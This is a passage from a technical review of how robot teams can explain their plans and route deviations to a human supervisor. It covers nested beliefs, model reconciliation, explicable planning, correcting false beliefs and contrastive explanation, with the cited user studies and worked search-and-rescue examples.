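Reasoner and Bezzo's planner stores close equivalents of plans with conditions attached, though it has no library of such plans. Using the invented arrival times from the earlier example, blue could report: "I found the task. Red would reach it last, so I am fetching red. This should save about 140 seconds."

| Clause | Part of the reason | What blue has stored |
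|---|---|---|
| I found the task | Event and changed belief | Its own entry in the epistemic state, now 1 instead of 0 |
| Red would reach it last | Belief about teammates | Predicted arrivals of 60 seconds for green and 300 for red |
| So I am fetching red | Intention | The behaviour "fetch red" |
| This should save about 140 seconds | Expected effect | Predicted finishes of 300 seconds if it waits and 160 if it fetches red |

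A robot can decide what to include in the message by changing each stored number in turn and rerunning the choice. If green's predicted arrival rose from 60 to 250 seconds, blue would still fetch red, because the team would be complete after 250 seconds, compared with 300 if blue waited. But if red's unaided arrival fell from 300 to 100 seconds, blue would stay where it was, because fetching red would take a 160-second round trip. The message should therefore include red's delay and omit green's exact arrival time.

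In a re-planning report from blue, only blue's own route would be an actual plan. Blue cannot talk to red or green, so it would have to fill in their routes with predictions. The short message omits all the routes, the meeting point, and the rejected option of fetching green.

The message also leaves out blue's second-order belief that red expects to find blue elsewhere. That belief affects how blue approaches red more than whether it goes. If the supervisor later asks why blue is swinging wide, blue could give the belief as its reason: "Red will turn away when it sees me unexpectedly, so I am approaching from the side away from the task."

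Both messages are constructed from parts that researchers developed separately. Reasoner and Bezzo's robots hold nested beliefs but do not explain them. Wang and colleagues' algorithm explains the actions of a single household robot, and Jakubczak and colleagues' robot models its user but has no robot teammates. Harbers and colleagues' agent has a teammate but leaves its belief about that teammate out of its explanations. None of these systems turns a robot team's nested beliefs into an explanation for a supervisor.

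### When a teammate has to guess

Blue can report its own reason only while its link to the supervisor works. If the link fails, the supervisor might ask green instead. Green can't read blue's records, so it has to infer a reason from what it has seen blue do.

*Accommodating Human Variability in Human-Robot Teams through Theory of Mind* (Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton, 2011) describes an early system of this kind, in which a robot looks for the most likely cause of a human teammate's unexpected action by simulating competing hypotheses about what the teammate was thinking. The hypotheses can differ in what the teammate knew, or in which of several possible courses of action the teammate took given the same knowledge.

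Hiatt, Khemlani and Trafton (2012) describe an example on a ship in *An explanatory reasoning framework for embodied agents*. A crew member tells a robot that the fire in compartment A is out and that a new one has started in compartment B. Laura then arrives and suggests going to A. The robot had expected her to choose B, because it assumes by default that people will do what it would do in their place. It simulates Laura several times, each time with different knowledge, and finds that her suggestion fits best if she has not heard the news. It then tells her about both fires.

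*ACT-R/E* (Trafton et al.) describes the experiment that tested the approach. Thirty-five people watched videos of a person working with three versions of a robot. The first inferred why the person had done something unexpected, the second only pointed out the discrepancy, and the third followed the person without comment. Viewers rated the robot's intelligence at 6.24, 5.00 and 2.81 out of 7 respectively, and found the first version the most natural. These ratings record viewers' impressions. The robot guesses correctly in the paper's examples, so the ratings don't show how people would respond to a confident but wrong guess.

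Green is in a harder position than that robot, which could check its guess by talking to the person concerned. Suppose green has seen blue off its expected route and, using the illustrative figures from the earlier calculation, estimates a probability of about 0.64 that blue has found the task. If green has not found the task itself, it cannot work out which teammate blue would fetch. An honest answer would be: "Blue is off its expected route. It may have found the task (about 64 per cent), but I have not heard from it."

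The remaining 36 per cent covers every other explanation, including an obstacle or a fault. Reasoner and Bezzo's robots consider only who has found the task, so they could not tell the supervisor which of these is more likely. Simulating how blue would move under each explanation might help. A robot avoiding an obstacle should curve back to its route, one with a failing motor should fall behind, and one going to fetch red should head for a point on red's predicted track. Green would have to keep blue in view long enough to see the difference.

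If green later reaches the beam, it can rerun blue's decision and add that blue is probably fetching red. This second inference makes the whole account less certain. If the probability of discovery were still 0.64, and green estimated a 0.8 probability that blue would then choose red, the combined probability would be 0.64 × 0.8, or about 0.51. A program that writes such messages would have to save these probabilities before the planner discards all but the most likely answer.

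A robot's report of its own reason can contain guesses too. In one of Reasoner and Bezzo's laboratory runs, the green robot found the task, fetched the blue robot and then went for the red one. Blue reached the task, inferred all of this and stayed there. Blue could report with certainty that it was staying and that it believed green had gone for red, but that belief could have been wrong. A careful message would separate what blue knew from what it inferred: "I am staying at the task. I think green found it first and is fetching red."

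## Fitting the explanation to what the supervisor believes

Blue's message about red suits a supervisor who doesn't know that blue has found the beam or that red would be slow to reach it. Other supervisors could find the same turn just as strange for different reasons. One already knows about the discovery and needs only the part about red. Another knows where red is but thinks the search is still going on, so "I found the task" is enough. A third knows both facts but still wonders why blue is driving across the building, because they assume the robots can call one another by radio. That supervisor needs to be told that blue has no way to contact red, which blue's message leaves out.

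Blue needs more than its own plan to choose among these messages. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) calls an explanation that considers only the planner's model a "soliloquy". Its alternative, model reconciliation, explains a plan by correcting only the parts of the listener's model that make the plan look wrong.

### Two models and one plan

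A planning model lists the facts that hold at the start, the goal and the possible actions, with the preconditions, effects and cost of each action. Model reconciliation uses two of them: the robot's own model, M_R, and the supervisor's idea of it, M_S. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π according to model M, and is infinite if the plan would fail. C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan that works. A plan needs explaining when:

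C(π, M_R) = C*(M_R), but C(π, M_S) > C*(M_S)

In other words, the robot can find nothing better, but the supervisor can. An explanation E is a set of corrections, each of which changes one item in M_S to match M_R. It is complete if the plan is also the cheapest in the corrected model:

C(π, M_S + E) = C*(M_S + E)

The smallest set that achieves this is a minimally complete explanation. The later book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines explanation in much the same way.

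Suppose a robot has to reach a room at the other end of a building. The supervisor's map shows a 40-metre corridor leading there, but the robot knows rubble has blocked it and takes a 70-metre route instead.

| Route | Supervisor's map | Robot's map | Supervisor's map after one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 40 m | Blocked | Blocked |
| Way round | 70 m | 70 m | 70 m |

The robot seems to be wasting 30 metres until the supervisor's map is corrected to show the blocked corridor. With that correction, the robot's route is the shortest on both maps. The maps might also differ in eleven other ways, such as jammed doors in another wing, but correcting those would not change which route is shortest. The robot therefore only needs to say, "The corridor is blocked, so I am going round."

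Sending all twelve differences would also be complete, but much longer. Another easy method is to send only the differences that concern actions in the robot's plan. That would fail badly here because the robot's plan does not use the corridor, so the message would leave it out.

A minimal explanation can also stop working later. Suppose there is a third route, 55 metres long, through a storeroom. The robot knows that the floor there has collapsed. The supervisor does not know this and wrongly thinks the door is locked. For now, the correction about the corridor is enough, because the supervisor has ruled out the storeroom for the wrong reason. If a colleague then mentions that the door is open, the robot's route will look 15 metres too long. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction can undo it. The shortest monotonic explanation here includes both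 the blocked corridor and the collapsed floor.

Sometimes several explanations are equally short. If a door has jammed at one end of the corridor and the ceiling has fallen in at the other, either fact would explain the detour. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, reports that people value such equivalent corrections differently. A supervisor about to send in a rescue crew would probably rather hear about the ceiling. The search for corrections can take this into account if each kind of correction has its own weight.

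The search starts from the supervisor's model and adds corrections until the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model. Chakraborti and colleagues tested it on standard planning problems after deleting random parts of the human's model. On two kinds of problem with ten differences between the models, the minimal explanation contained only one to three corrections. On logistics problems with five differences, it contained four or five.

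The search can also be slow. In a separate test, one problem took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. An approximate version skips the full check for optimality, but on two of the logistics problems it returned three corrections when a complete explanation needed five. Route explanations should be easier to find because a program can check each corrected map with an ordinary shortest-path search.

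### What people did with map corrections

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues later tested the idea on people in a paper with the same main title, subtitled *An Empirical Study*. Both experiments used maps of a search-and-rescue site where rubble had blocked some paths.

In the first experiment, 22 people played the robot. Each had to explain 12 routes to a teammate with a different map by marking changes on the teammate's map. Twelve people could mark as much as they liked, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The researchers told the other 10 to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. Because everyone had to annotate the map, the experiment could not show whether people would naturally explain a route that way.

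In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander outside the building. They saw a map that might be out of date and a route proposed by the robot, and had to decide whether the route was the best possible or merely workable. They could also pass, or ask for an explanation, which appeared as changes to their map. They gained 50 points for a correct judgement, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for an explanation. The researchers also told them they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible route, although none of the routes were impossible.

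Each explanation gave every difference, a minimally complete set of differences, or a set that guaranteed only that the route would work. People who asked for an explanation usually judged the route correctly, whichever kind they received. Most also agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand.

This is good evidence that people can use map corrections to judge a route, but weaker evidence that shorter explanations are better, because the players also did well with the full list of differences. The players judged one robot's routes in a game and did not have to decide whether to intervene in a team's work. The researchers had also given the players their maps, so the robot's model of each player's map was exactly right.

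In about 40 per cent of the cases where the robot's route was not the best one on the players' own map, they did not ask for an explanation, although the theory predicts that they would. Chakraborti and colleagues think this was most likely because people cannot always work out the best route, whereas the theory assumes they plan as well as the robot does. A supervisor's silence is therefore poor evidence that they agree with the robot.

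Some people in the first experiment also explained less than the theory required when they imagined that the robot had already finished its route. If the supervisor's map shows rubble in a passage and the robot drives through it, the supervisor can work out that the passage is clear. A robot explaining a completed deviation can therefore leave out anything the supervisor can already infer from its success.

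### Explaining or doing what the supervisor expects

A robot can avoid some explanations by taking the route that the supervisor expects. Planning researchers call such a plan explicable. Zakershahrak, Sonawane and colleagues, in *Interactive Plan Explicability in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe the choice as finding the plan with the lowest value of:

cost(π) + α × distance(π, expected plan)

The weight α sets how much extra distance the robot will travel to look sensible to the supervisor. Suppose the 40-metre corridor is clear after all, but a fallen wall has opened a 35-metre shortcut that the supervisor does not know about. If the shortcut involves four unexpected moves, and each counts as one unit of distance multiplied by α, it scores 35 + 4α, against 40 for the corridor. The robot should take the corridor if α is above 1.25.

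When rubble blocks the corridor, the robot cannot do what the supervisor expects, so it has to explain. Blue could carry on exploring as expected, but the team would then finish 140 seconds later, according to the invented times from earlier. Explaining the change in one line of text clearly takes less time. A robot can also compromise by taking a route closer to the expected one and explaining what still looks odd.

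To estimate what people expect, Zakershahrak and colleagues had them direct a simulated robot around a disaster site with obstacles only the robot could sense. After each robot action, the system asked them whether it made sense, and a program learned to predict their answers from 34 recorded runs. On four test problems, the share of understandable actions in plans made using these predictions was within 0.1 per cent of the share in runs with real people. The share in a standard planner's plans differed by 13.9 per cent. Four problems are very few, and the researchers counted every human action in their method's plans as understandable, which makes its score look better.

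In the user study by Chakraborti and colleagues, people asked for far fewer explanations when the robot's route was the best one on their own map. They still asked about a third of the time, perhaps because the penalties made them cautious. So doing what the supervisor expects reduces the need for explanations but does not remove it.

### Disagreements about whether a plan will work

A supervisor may worry about whether the plan will work at all, which is a more basic question than whether a route is the shortest. *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2022) expresses the conditions for a plan π to achieve a goal G as a formula, VAL(π, G). A program can compute this formula by working backwards from the goal.

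In their example, a rescuer called Bob is in a hall and wants a medical kit. He plans to walk to room A and pick it up. For the last step to work, Bob and the kit must both be in room A. Before he walks there, he must be in the hall and the kit must already be in room A:

VAL(Bob's plan, Bob has the kit) = (kit in room A) ∧ (Bob in hall)

Agents can have beliefs about this formula, and about what others believe about it. Bob's teammate Alice, a robot or virtual assistant, believes that the kit is in room B and that Bob thinks it is in room A. She therefore believes that his plan will fail and that he expects it to succeed. Shvo and colleagues call this a discrepancy. Formally, if B_A means "Alice believes" and B_B means "Bob believes", Alice perceives a discrepancy about a formula φ when:

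¬(B_A φ ∧ B_A B_B φ) ∧ ¬(B_A ¬φ ∧ B_A B_B ¬φ)

That is, Alice believes neither that she and Bob agree φ is true nor that they agree it is false. By this definition, there is also a discrepancy if she has no idea what Bob thinks.

Alice can resolve the discrepancy by changing Bob's belief, for example by telling him that the kit is not in room A. Or she can carry the kit to room A, which brings her own belief into line with his and lets his plan work. Likewise, a robot could tell its supervisor that the corridor is blocked or, if it has the right tools, clear the rubble.

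The planner needs constraints on how it reaches agreement. Suppose a robot plans to go through an open door that its supervisor wrongly thinks is locked. The robot could end the disagreement by locking the door, and then both would believe the plan will fail. Shvo and colleagues rule out such solutions by requiring the robot to preserve its own view of whether the plan works.

#### When the mistake is about somebody else's belief

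A third teammate, Mary, knows that the kit is in room B but wrongly thinks Bob knows this too. When Bob heads for room A, his behaviour makes no sense to her. Alice has to tell her that Bob believes the kit is in room A. Telling her where the kit is would not help, because she already knows.

Supervisors of robot teams could easily make Mary's mistake. A supervisor may know every position on the map and still find blue's wide approach pointless, because they wrongly think red knows that blue is coming. Blue has to tell the supervisor that red doesn't know this, and to choose that message, blue must represent what the supervisor thinks red believes.

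Such corrections can soon go out of date. If Alice tells Mary about Bob's mistake and then corrects Bob without Mary hearing, Mary will again be wrong about what Bob believes. Shvo and colleagues' program handles one pair of agents at a time, so Alice would have to run it separately for Bob and Mary. The researchers suggest adapting it to consider all the messages together.

Their experiments measured how long the program took to resolve discrepancies at different depths of nested belief. Depth 2 covers what Alice believes Bob believes, and depth 3 covers what she believes Mary believes about Bob's beliefs. These are some of the average times in seconds:

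| Test problems | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 1.93 | 2.31 | 1,552 |
| Rovers | 1.39 | 2.88 | 1,429 |
| Driverlog | 1.51 | 3.77 | 473 |
| Depots | 20.93 | 37.41 | 4,028 |
| Logistics | 47.19 | 59.33 | Out of memory |

The number of agents also rose, from two to three to five, so depth was not the only cause of the increase. The message about red needs depth 3, which took a few seconds on some problems but about a minute on others. After a minute, blue might have finished its manoeuvre.

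The program chose to communicate in 74 per cent of the problems where both talking and acting were possible. Shvo and colleagues attribute this to their problem setup, in which passing on a fact usually took one action and moving objects took several. Real communication may be harder, because a supervisor can miss a message or disbelieve it.

They also tested the messages on 40 people recruited online, who imagined being on an emergency response team with a virtual assistant. In one scenario, participants had to plan how to fetch supplies after being told the supply tent was at the east end of the base, when it was at the west end. Nobody produced a working plan at first, but all 40 did after the assistant corrected them. In the other scenario, participants had to predict a teammate's plan, and the assistant's message raised accuracy from 5 to 95 per cent.

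The prediction task is closer to a supervisor's job, because a supervisor must understand what someone else is about to do. However, the researchers deliberately gave people misleading information and did not compare the assistant's messages with any other kind. The study shows that the messages contained enough information to correct the mistakes, but not that they were better than a simpler warning or a full report.

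### Keeping track of a person's false beliefs

Alice starts with a list of what Bob and Mary believe, but a real robot has to infer this. Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, built a robot that estimates where a person thinks things are. It keeps one map of the objects it has seen and another of what it thinks the person has seen. Whenever the person comes into view, the robot estimates the path they have taken since it last saw them. It then works out which objects they would have passed and updates the second map.

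The researchers tested this in a simulated house where somebody had moved most of the objects while the owner was out. As the owner walked around, the robot estimated where the owner believed each object to be, and was off by about 36 centimetres on average. Part of this error came from the simulator, since the error was almost 25 centimetres even when nothing had moved.

The robot then used a language model to pick out the misplaced objects that mattered for an activity such as cooking. With the most precise method, 77 per cent of the objects it chose were relevant, but it missed 59 per cent of those it should have mentioned. Another method missed only 14 per cent, but nearly half of the objects it chose were irrelevant.

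A supervisor's control station could keep a similar record of what has appeared on the screen. If the blocked corridor has never appeared there, the supervisor probably does not know about it. But Kolb and colleagues assumed in their simulation that people notice everything in view. A busy supervisor will not, so the record would show what they had a chance to learn rather than what they believe.

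Other recent systems connect a person's false belief to a helpful action. In *MindPower* (2025), a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, writes out its reasoning before it acts. In one example, David leaves a mug on a table and Mia puts it in the dishwasher while he is away. The robot states where David thinks the mug is, where it really is and what it intends to do, then fetches the mug for him. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) stays silent about a person's false belief until that belief stops them from completing their task. *BeliefNest* (2025) provides a simulator for developing such abilities. Software agents in the simulator correctly inferred others' beliefs and predicted what they would do.

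These systems support only the step of identifying what a person has got wrong. The person is usually in the same building, where the robot can watch them, and the mistake is about an object rather than a robot's plan. A robot can solve David's problem by fetching his mug, without explaining anything, but a supervisor deciding whether to override blue needs an explanation.

### When the robot is wrong about the supervisor

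The main objection to all these methods is that the robot's model of the supervisor is a guess. If the robot wrongly assumes the supervisor knows about the rubble, it won't explain its detour, which will then look like a fault. If it explains the rubble to a supervisor who is wondering about the storeroom, it will waste their time and leave them just as puzzled.

Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that a robot would have to learn the person's model, but their method assumed the robot already had it. In the later user study, they argued that this assumption was reasonable for search and rescue because teams start with a shared map, such as a building's blueprint. The map gives the robot a good first guess at the supervisor's model, but that guess becomes less reliable as the supervisor hears from other robots, talks to colleagues and forgets things.

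#### Letting the supervisor ask

A supervisor's question can directly reveal a mistaken belief. A supervisor who asks "Why aren't you using the corridor?" probably thinks it is open. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that has no complete model of its user. When the user asks why the robot cannot do something, a language model compares the question with the robot's records. It checks whether the records include that kind of object, whether the action is already possible, whether the robot can locate the object, and whether the action has an unmet condition. The explanation is based on the first check that accounts for the question.

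The user can then disagree. If the robot says it cannot open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the robot will change its record. This fixes a serious weakness in model reconciliation as Chakraborti and colleagues define it, where every correction moves the person's model towards the robot's. If the supervisor knows that a crew cleared the corridor ten minutes ago and the robot does not, the robot's model needs correcting.

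Besch and colleagues tested the explanations on recorded scenes. All were correct when the robot had failed to locate an object, but only 78.8 per cent were correct when a condition for the action was unmet. Many of the errors came from obscure names in the robot's records, such as a kitchen cabinet listed under its IKEA product name. Adding a small dictionary of these names raised accuracy to 92.4 per cent. The researchers have not yet tested whether the explanations help users.

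The robot can also question the supervisor. Besch and colleagues cite a method from *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) in which the robot infers the person's model through a rule-based dialogue. A robot might ask, "Does your map show the corridor as open?" before explaining its detour. Asking would be more reliable than guessing, but it interrupts the supervisor, who could take longer to answer the question than to read the explanation.

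#### Explaining in steps

When the robot is unsure what the supervisor has got wrong, it can offer the most likely correction first and add another if they are still puzzled. For example, suppose the supervisor has made one mistake, and there is a 70 per cent chance that they wrongly think the corridor is open and a 30 per cent chance that they wrongly think the storeroom is passable. If the robot starts with the corridor, it sends an average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 facts, instead of the two it would send by giving both corrections every time.

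This saving depends on the supervisor speaking up. If they stayed silent 40 per cent of the time, as people did in the user study, 12 per cent of these exchanges (0.3 × 0.4) would end with the supervisor still mistaken. Explaining in steps therefore suits minor detours better than deviations where a wrong override would have serious consequences.

#### Planning for several possible supervisors

The robot could instead send a conformant explanation, which works for every set of beliefs the supervisor might plausibly have. In the example, it would contain both facts, the blocked corridor and the collapsed floor. This approach does not rely on the supervisor to ask questions, but the explanation grows longer as the robot becomes less sure of what the supervisor knows.

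In *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs*, Zhang and Williams (2023) let the robot decide whether to communicate. In their example, a robot fetches a mug or a glass while a person chooses coffee or juice. Coffee must go in the mug and juice in the glass, but the person may not know this. If the person chooses first, the robot can simply fetch the matching container. If the robot has to go first, it can explain the rule, announce that it is planning on coffee, or ask which drink the person wants.

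The program, EPike, simulates what might happen after each option. When more than one situation is possible, it scores the option by its worst possible outcome. As a penalty for communicating, it then multiplies the score by 0.9 for an explanation or question and by 0.85 for an announcement of intent. Suppose fetching the mug silently would fail if the person did not know the rule, while explaining first would guarantee success. Silence would score 0 and the explanation 0.9. Any action that would surprise the other agent also scores 0, so EPike explains such an action before taking it. In a supervised team, that would mean telling the supervisor about a deviation before it appears on the map.

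In a test without human participants, Zhang and Williams compared pairs of EPike agents with pairs that assumed their partners shared all their beliefs. The EPike pairs succeeded more often when they had enough computing time, and they consistently made fewer fatal mistakes. The program slowed considerably as the agents' beliefs differed more. EPike usually failed because it found no good action in time and did nothing. If a robot stopped like this while working out what its supervisor believed, the pause would be another deviation for the supervisor to understand.

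## Answering why one robot or route was chosen over another

A supervisor who asks "Why aren't you using the corridor?" has named the alternative they expected. Such a question is contrastive, meaning that it asks why P happened rather than Q. Q, the alternative the questioner has in mind, is called the foil, and people often leave it out. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) cites the psychologist Denis Hilton's view that every "why" question contains an unspoken "rather than".

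The foil determines which facts belong in the answer. With the invented arrival times from earlier, "Why did blue turn?" has at least four answers:

| What the supervisor expected | Decisive difference |
|---|---|
| Blue keeps exploring | Blue has already found the task |
| Blue waits at the task | The team would be complete after 300 seconds instead of 160 |
| Blue fetches green | Red would still take 300 seconds to arrive |
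| Green fetches red | Green does not know where the task is, and blue cannot tell it |

Blue's earlier message left out the option of fetching green. To a supervisor who expected exactly that, it is the only part worth hearing.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, describes a program that collects the beliefs, goals and preferences behind an action, then removes those that do not help to explain why the agent rejected the foil, the alternative the person asked about. In one example, an agent picks up its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to the shop's. If someone asks why it took its own card rather than a colleague's, the explanation has only two parts, that it had its own card and that it prefers to use that one. In tests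 on 1,000 random plan structures, the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full one had more than about ten parts.

### Why teams raise more of these questions

A supervisor watching one robot can ask about its route or the order of its tasks. With a team, they can also ask why a particular robot got each job, and the answers depend on one another. If someone moves a debris-clearing job from a fast ambulance to a slow dump truck, the truck will reach its other jobs later, any task that depends on those jobs will start later, and the truck's new route may cross another robot's. With just four robots and seven tasks, each done by one robot, a supervisor could ask 21 questions of the form "Why isn't this robot doing that task?"

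*Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning* (Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with four experts on multi-robot planning and questionnaires from ten. The experts' questions included why one robot waited for another, why a robot always had priority and why congestion kept forming in the same place. Several wanted explanations that identify a "core event", such as a blocked path that delayed one robot, which then delayed others. They also criticised a sample explanation for discussing one robot and ignoring the others its route affected. These experts mostly develop and tune planners, so a supervisor in an emergency might have different questions.

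### How CE-MRS answers a question about a team

Schneider, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CE-MRS*, built a system for people who review a team's plan before the robots set out. The planner works from a description of each robot's speed and capabilities, each task's requirements, and which tasks must come before others. The system answers a question in five steps:

1. The supervisor proposes a different allocation, for example by asking why the dump truck isn't clearing debris pile D1.
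2. The planner works out a schedule for that allocation, and then the routes.
3. The program compares the two plans. It lists every changed assignment and calculates the percentage change in the total time, each task's time and each robot's time.
4. It discards time differences below a threshold of 10 per cent, but keeps all the changed assignments.
5. A template turns what remains into short statements.

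If the proposed allocation is impossible, the program gives the cause instead. The cause may be that a robot lacks a capability, a task comes too early, or no usable route exists.

In one of the paper's examples, moving D1 from the ambulance to the dump truck raises the total time from 45.55 to 63.4 minutes. The message to the supervisor includes both totals, a statement that D1 would take much longer, and the two vehicles' speeds as a possible reason. The machine has to replan the whole mission to produce this message, but the supervisor reads only the decisive differences.

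The percentages in these messages need careful wording. The message gives the increase from 45.55 to 63.4 minutes as 32 per cent, but it is 39 per cent. The program seems to divide the difference by the average of the two times. If so, "154% more time" for D1 means nearly eight times as long, though most readers would take it to mean about two and a half times as long.

A percentage threshold also doesn't account for what is at stake. An extra four minutes on a 45-minute mission would fall below it, even if someone was waiting to be rescued. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) found a more general drawback to leaving things out in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, where 100 people rated explanations of a single robot's route. Explanations that covered only the critical moves were quicker to read than a list of every move, but people understood less from them.

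The comparison also tests only the alternative that the supervisor proposes. If they give D1 to the truck, the truck keeps its other jobs. A better plan might give one of those jobs to a firetruck, but the supervisor would have to propose that too.

### The baseline

Schneider and colleagues compared their system with CMAoE, a method from Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*. CMAoE adds the user's request to the problem as a fixed requirement and solves it again, looking for the solution with the highest value of:

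α × quality − β × number of changes

A large α gives the best solution that meets the request. A large β gives the one closest to the original, which shortens the explanation but can make the user's idea look worse than it is. On small vehicle-routing problems, the two settings gave equally good solutions with equally long explanations in only 9 of 100 cases, so the choice matters for routes. The program then lists what changed and how much each change improves or worsens the solution.

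Zehtabi and colleagues tested these explanations on 207 computer science students, who saw solutions that were deliberately bad for them. In the vehicle-routing problem, average satisfaction was 2.14 out of 5 before any explanation and 2.92 after a full one. The desire to complain fell from 3.89 to 2.85. A control message, "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated", left satisfaction at 2.04.

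These results are good for people who must accept an unwelcome but optimal decision. However, a supervisor is supposed to object when a plan is wrong, so making them less inclined to complain helps only if the plan is right.

### Better repairs, poor judgement

In the study by Schneider and colleagues, 22 people each reviewed plans for six simulated emergencies. A dump truck, two firetrucks and an ambulance had seven tasks, including clearing debris, rescuing people and defusing a bomb. The planner's description was correct in two scenarios. In each of the other four, the researchers had planted five errors, such as a wrong speed or a capability a robot lacked.

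Participants first judged whether the plan looked sound. If they suspected a fault, they could try other allocations, read the explanations and correct the description. Half used CE-MRS and half used CMAoE.

| Result | CE-MRS | CMAoE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements of the plan before explanations | 77.3% | 69.7% |
| Planted errors fixed | 62.7% | 29.5% |
| Needless corrections, on average | 1.33 | 5.24 |
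| Scenarios that ended with an error remaining | 75% | 100% |
| Correct judgements of the final plan | 18.2% | 22.7% |

CE-MRS probably helped people fix errors because it showed the values the planner was using. In the D1 example, the message gives the ambulance's speed as 40 metres per second, when it should be 8. When a planted error made a proposed allocation impossible, CMAoE reported only that it could not run, whereas CE-MRS listed the robots' capabilities and the task's requirements. CE-MRS users fixed significantly more errors in capabilities and requirements, but not in speeds. Only two of the 20 planted errors concerned speeds, so the study was a weak test of whether CE-MRS helps with them.

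Both groups received contrastive explanations. The study is therefore better evidence for showing supervisors the planner's inputs than for contrastive explanation in general.

Participants could declare the final plan correct or say that errors remained, and their scores of about 20 per cent were much worse than guessing. Since most of the scenarios still had errors, these scores suggest that people usually thought they had finished when they had not. Before the explanations, the CMAoE group scored 69.7 per cent, only slightly more than the 66.7 per cent that someone would have scored by calling every plan faulty, since four of the six plans came from faulty descriptions.

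One likely reason is that the planner computes both plans from the same description. Listed at 40 metres per second, the ambulance appears ten times as fast as the dump truck, when it is only twice as fast. Any plan that uses the truck instead will look far too slow, and the explanation will report the difference as the planner computed it. Fixing one error also doesn't show how many remain. Schneider and colleagues note that neither kind of explanation was designed to show whether a plan is optimal.

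A supervisor's approval after reading such explanations is therefore poor evidence that a plan is correct. Someone should check the description against an independent source, such as the vehicles' data sheets. Participants who thought a plan was sound could move on without seeing any explanation, so a system that explains only when asked will not catch faults that look normal. The study had only 11 people in each group, and they reviewed plans in advance, so it does not show whether contrastive explanations help a supervisor decide to stop a robot that is already moving.

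### Showing that routes do not collide

Sometimes a supervisor only wants to know whether the robots will hit each other. A map of all their routes is little help, because two lines may cross at a point that the robots pass minutes apart. *Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian, 2022) divides the plan into periods during which no paths cross, and draws a separate picture for each. The program extends each period until a robot would enter a place that another robot has already used in that period, then starts a new one. The supervisor just has to check that the lines in each picture do not touch.

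A plan for 30 robots on a 33-by-33 grid needed about 24 pictures. When the researchers' planner also looked for routes that were easier to show, the number fell to about six, but the paths were longer. In a shorter paper by Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian, *Explainable Multi-Robot Motion Planning via Segmentation*, a nine-robot warehouse plan went from seven pictures to two. The experiments measured computing time, path length and the number of pictures, but not how well people spotted collisions.

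This method can itself produce puzzling routes, because a robot may take a longer route only to make the picture easier to check. The pictures do not explain such choices. In an example from *MAPS-X* (2020), one robot waits for another to get well ahead before following it into a corridor. The pictures show that the robots stay apart, but not why that particular robot had to wait. To find out, the supervisor would need to compare the plan with one in which the robots enter in the opposite order. *A Hyper-Logical View on Multi-Agent Path Planning* (2026) proposes, as future work, a formal way to identify which relations between robots' paths caused a delay or prevented a conflict.

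### When the foil is wrong, or better than the plan

A contrastive answer can fail if the program guesses wrong about which alternative the person has in mind. Winikoff analysed responses from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. They preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full ones in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. In one scenario, the program explained why the robot had flipped the pancake with a spatula rather than tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which may have been what people wanted to know. Winikoff suggests letting users state the alternative themselves. A supervisor could do this by selecting another robot or route on the map.

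The foil, the alternative the supervisor asks about, may also turn out to be better than the plan. Schneider and colleagues define explanations for alternatives that are impossible, equally good or worse, but not for better ones, though their template could presumably report them. This case is realistic because most large planning systems do not guarantee the best solution, according to experts interviewed by Brandao and colleagues. The supervisor then needs to know why the planner did not choose the better alternative, more than they need a justification of the plan. The planner might have discarded a good option early or given another robot priority.

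Recent methods add other kinds of difference to the comparison:

- The program described by Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues (2025), in *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans*, compares two plans by cost, duration and number of tasks, and describes only what differs.
- Merhout and Inclezan's program forces the alternative into a hospital's nurse schedule, solves it again and reports any rules that the new schedule breaks. A robot could similarly explain that a shorter route would block a fire exit.
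- *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) looks for the smallest change to the problem that would make the requested plan possible. For example, the dump truck could have rescued someone if it had carried a stretcher.

These works extend what a program can say about an alternative, but they do not test whether it helps someone supervise a robot team.

### Adding what the robot believed

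CE-MRS compares plans made from one central description, whereas blue acts on its own estimates of its teammates. The experts consulted by Brandao and colleagues also recognised this kind of cause, listing wrong or insufficient information in decentralised systems as a possible explanation.

Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, describe how a single robot could use its beliefs to explain its choice of route. In their example, a rover in a nuclear waste store is heading for waypoint B when it detects an apparent obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. If the operator asks why it chose C, the rover can cite its belief about the obstacle and show an image so the operator can check that belief. The researchers had not yet built the system.

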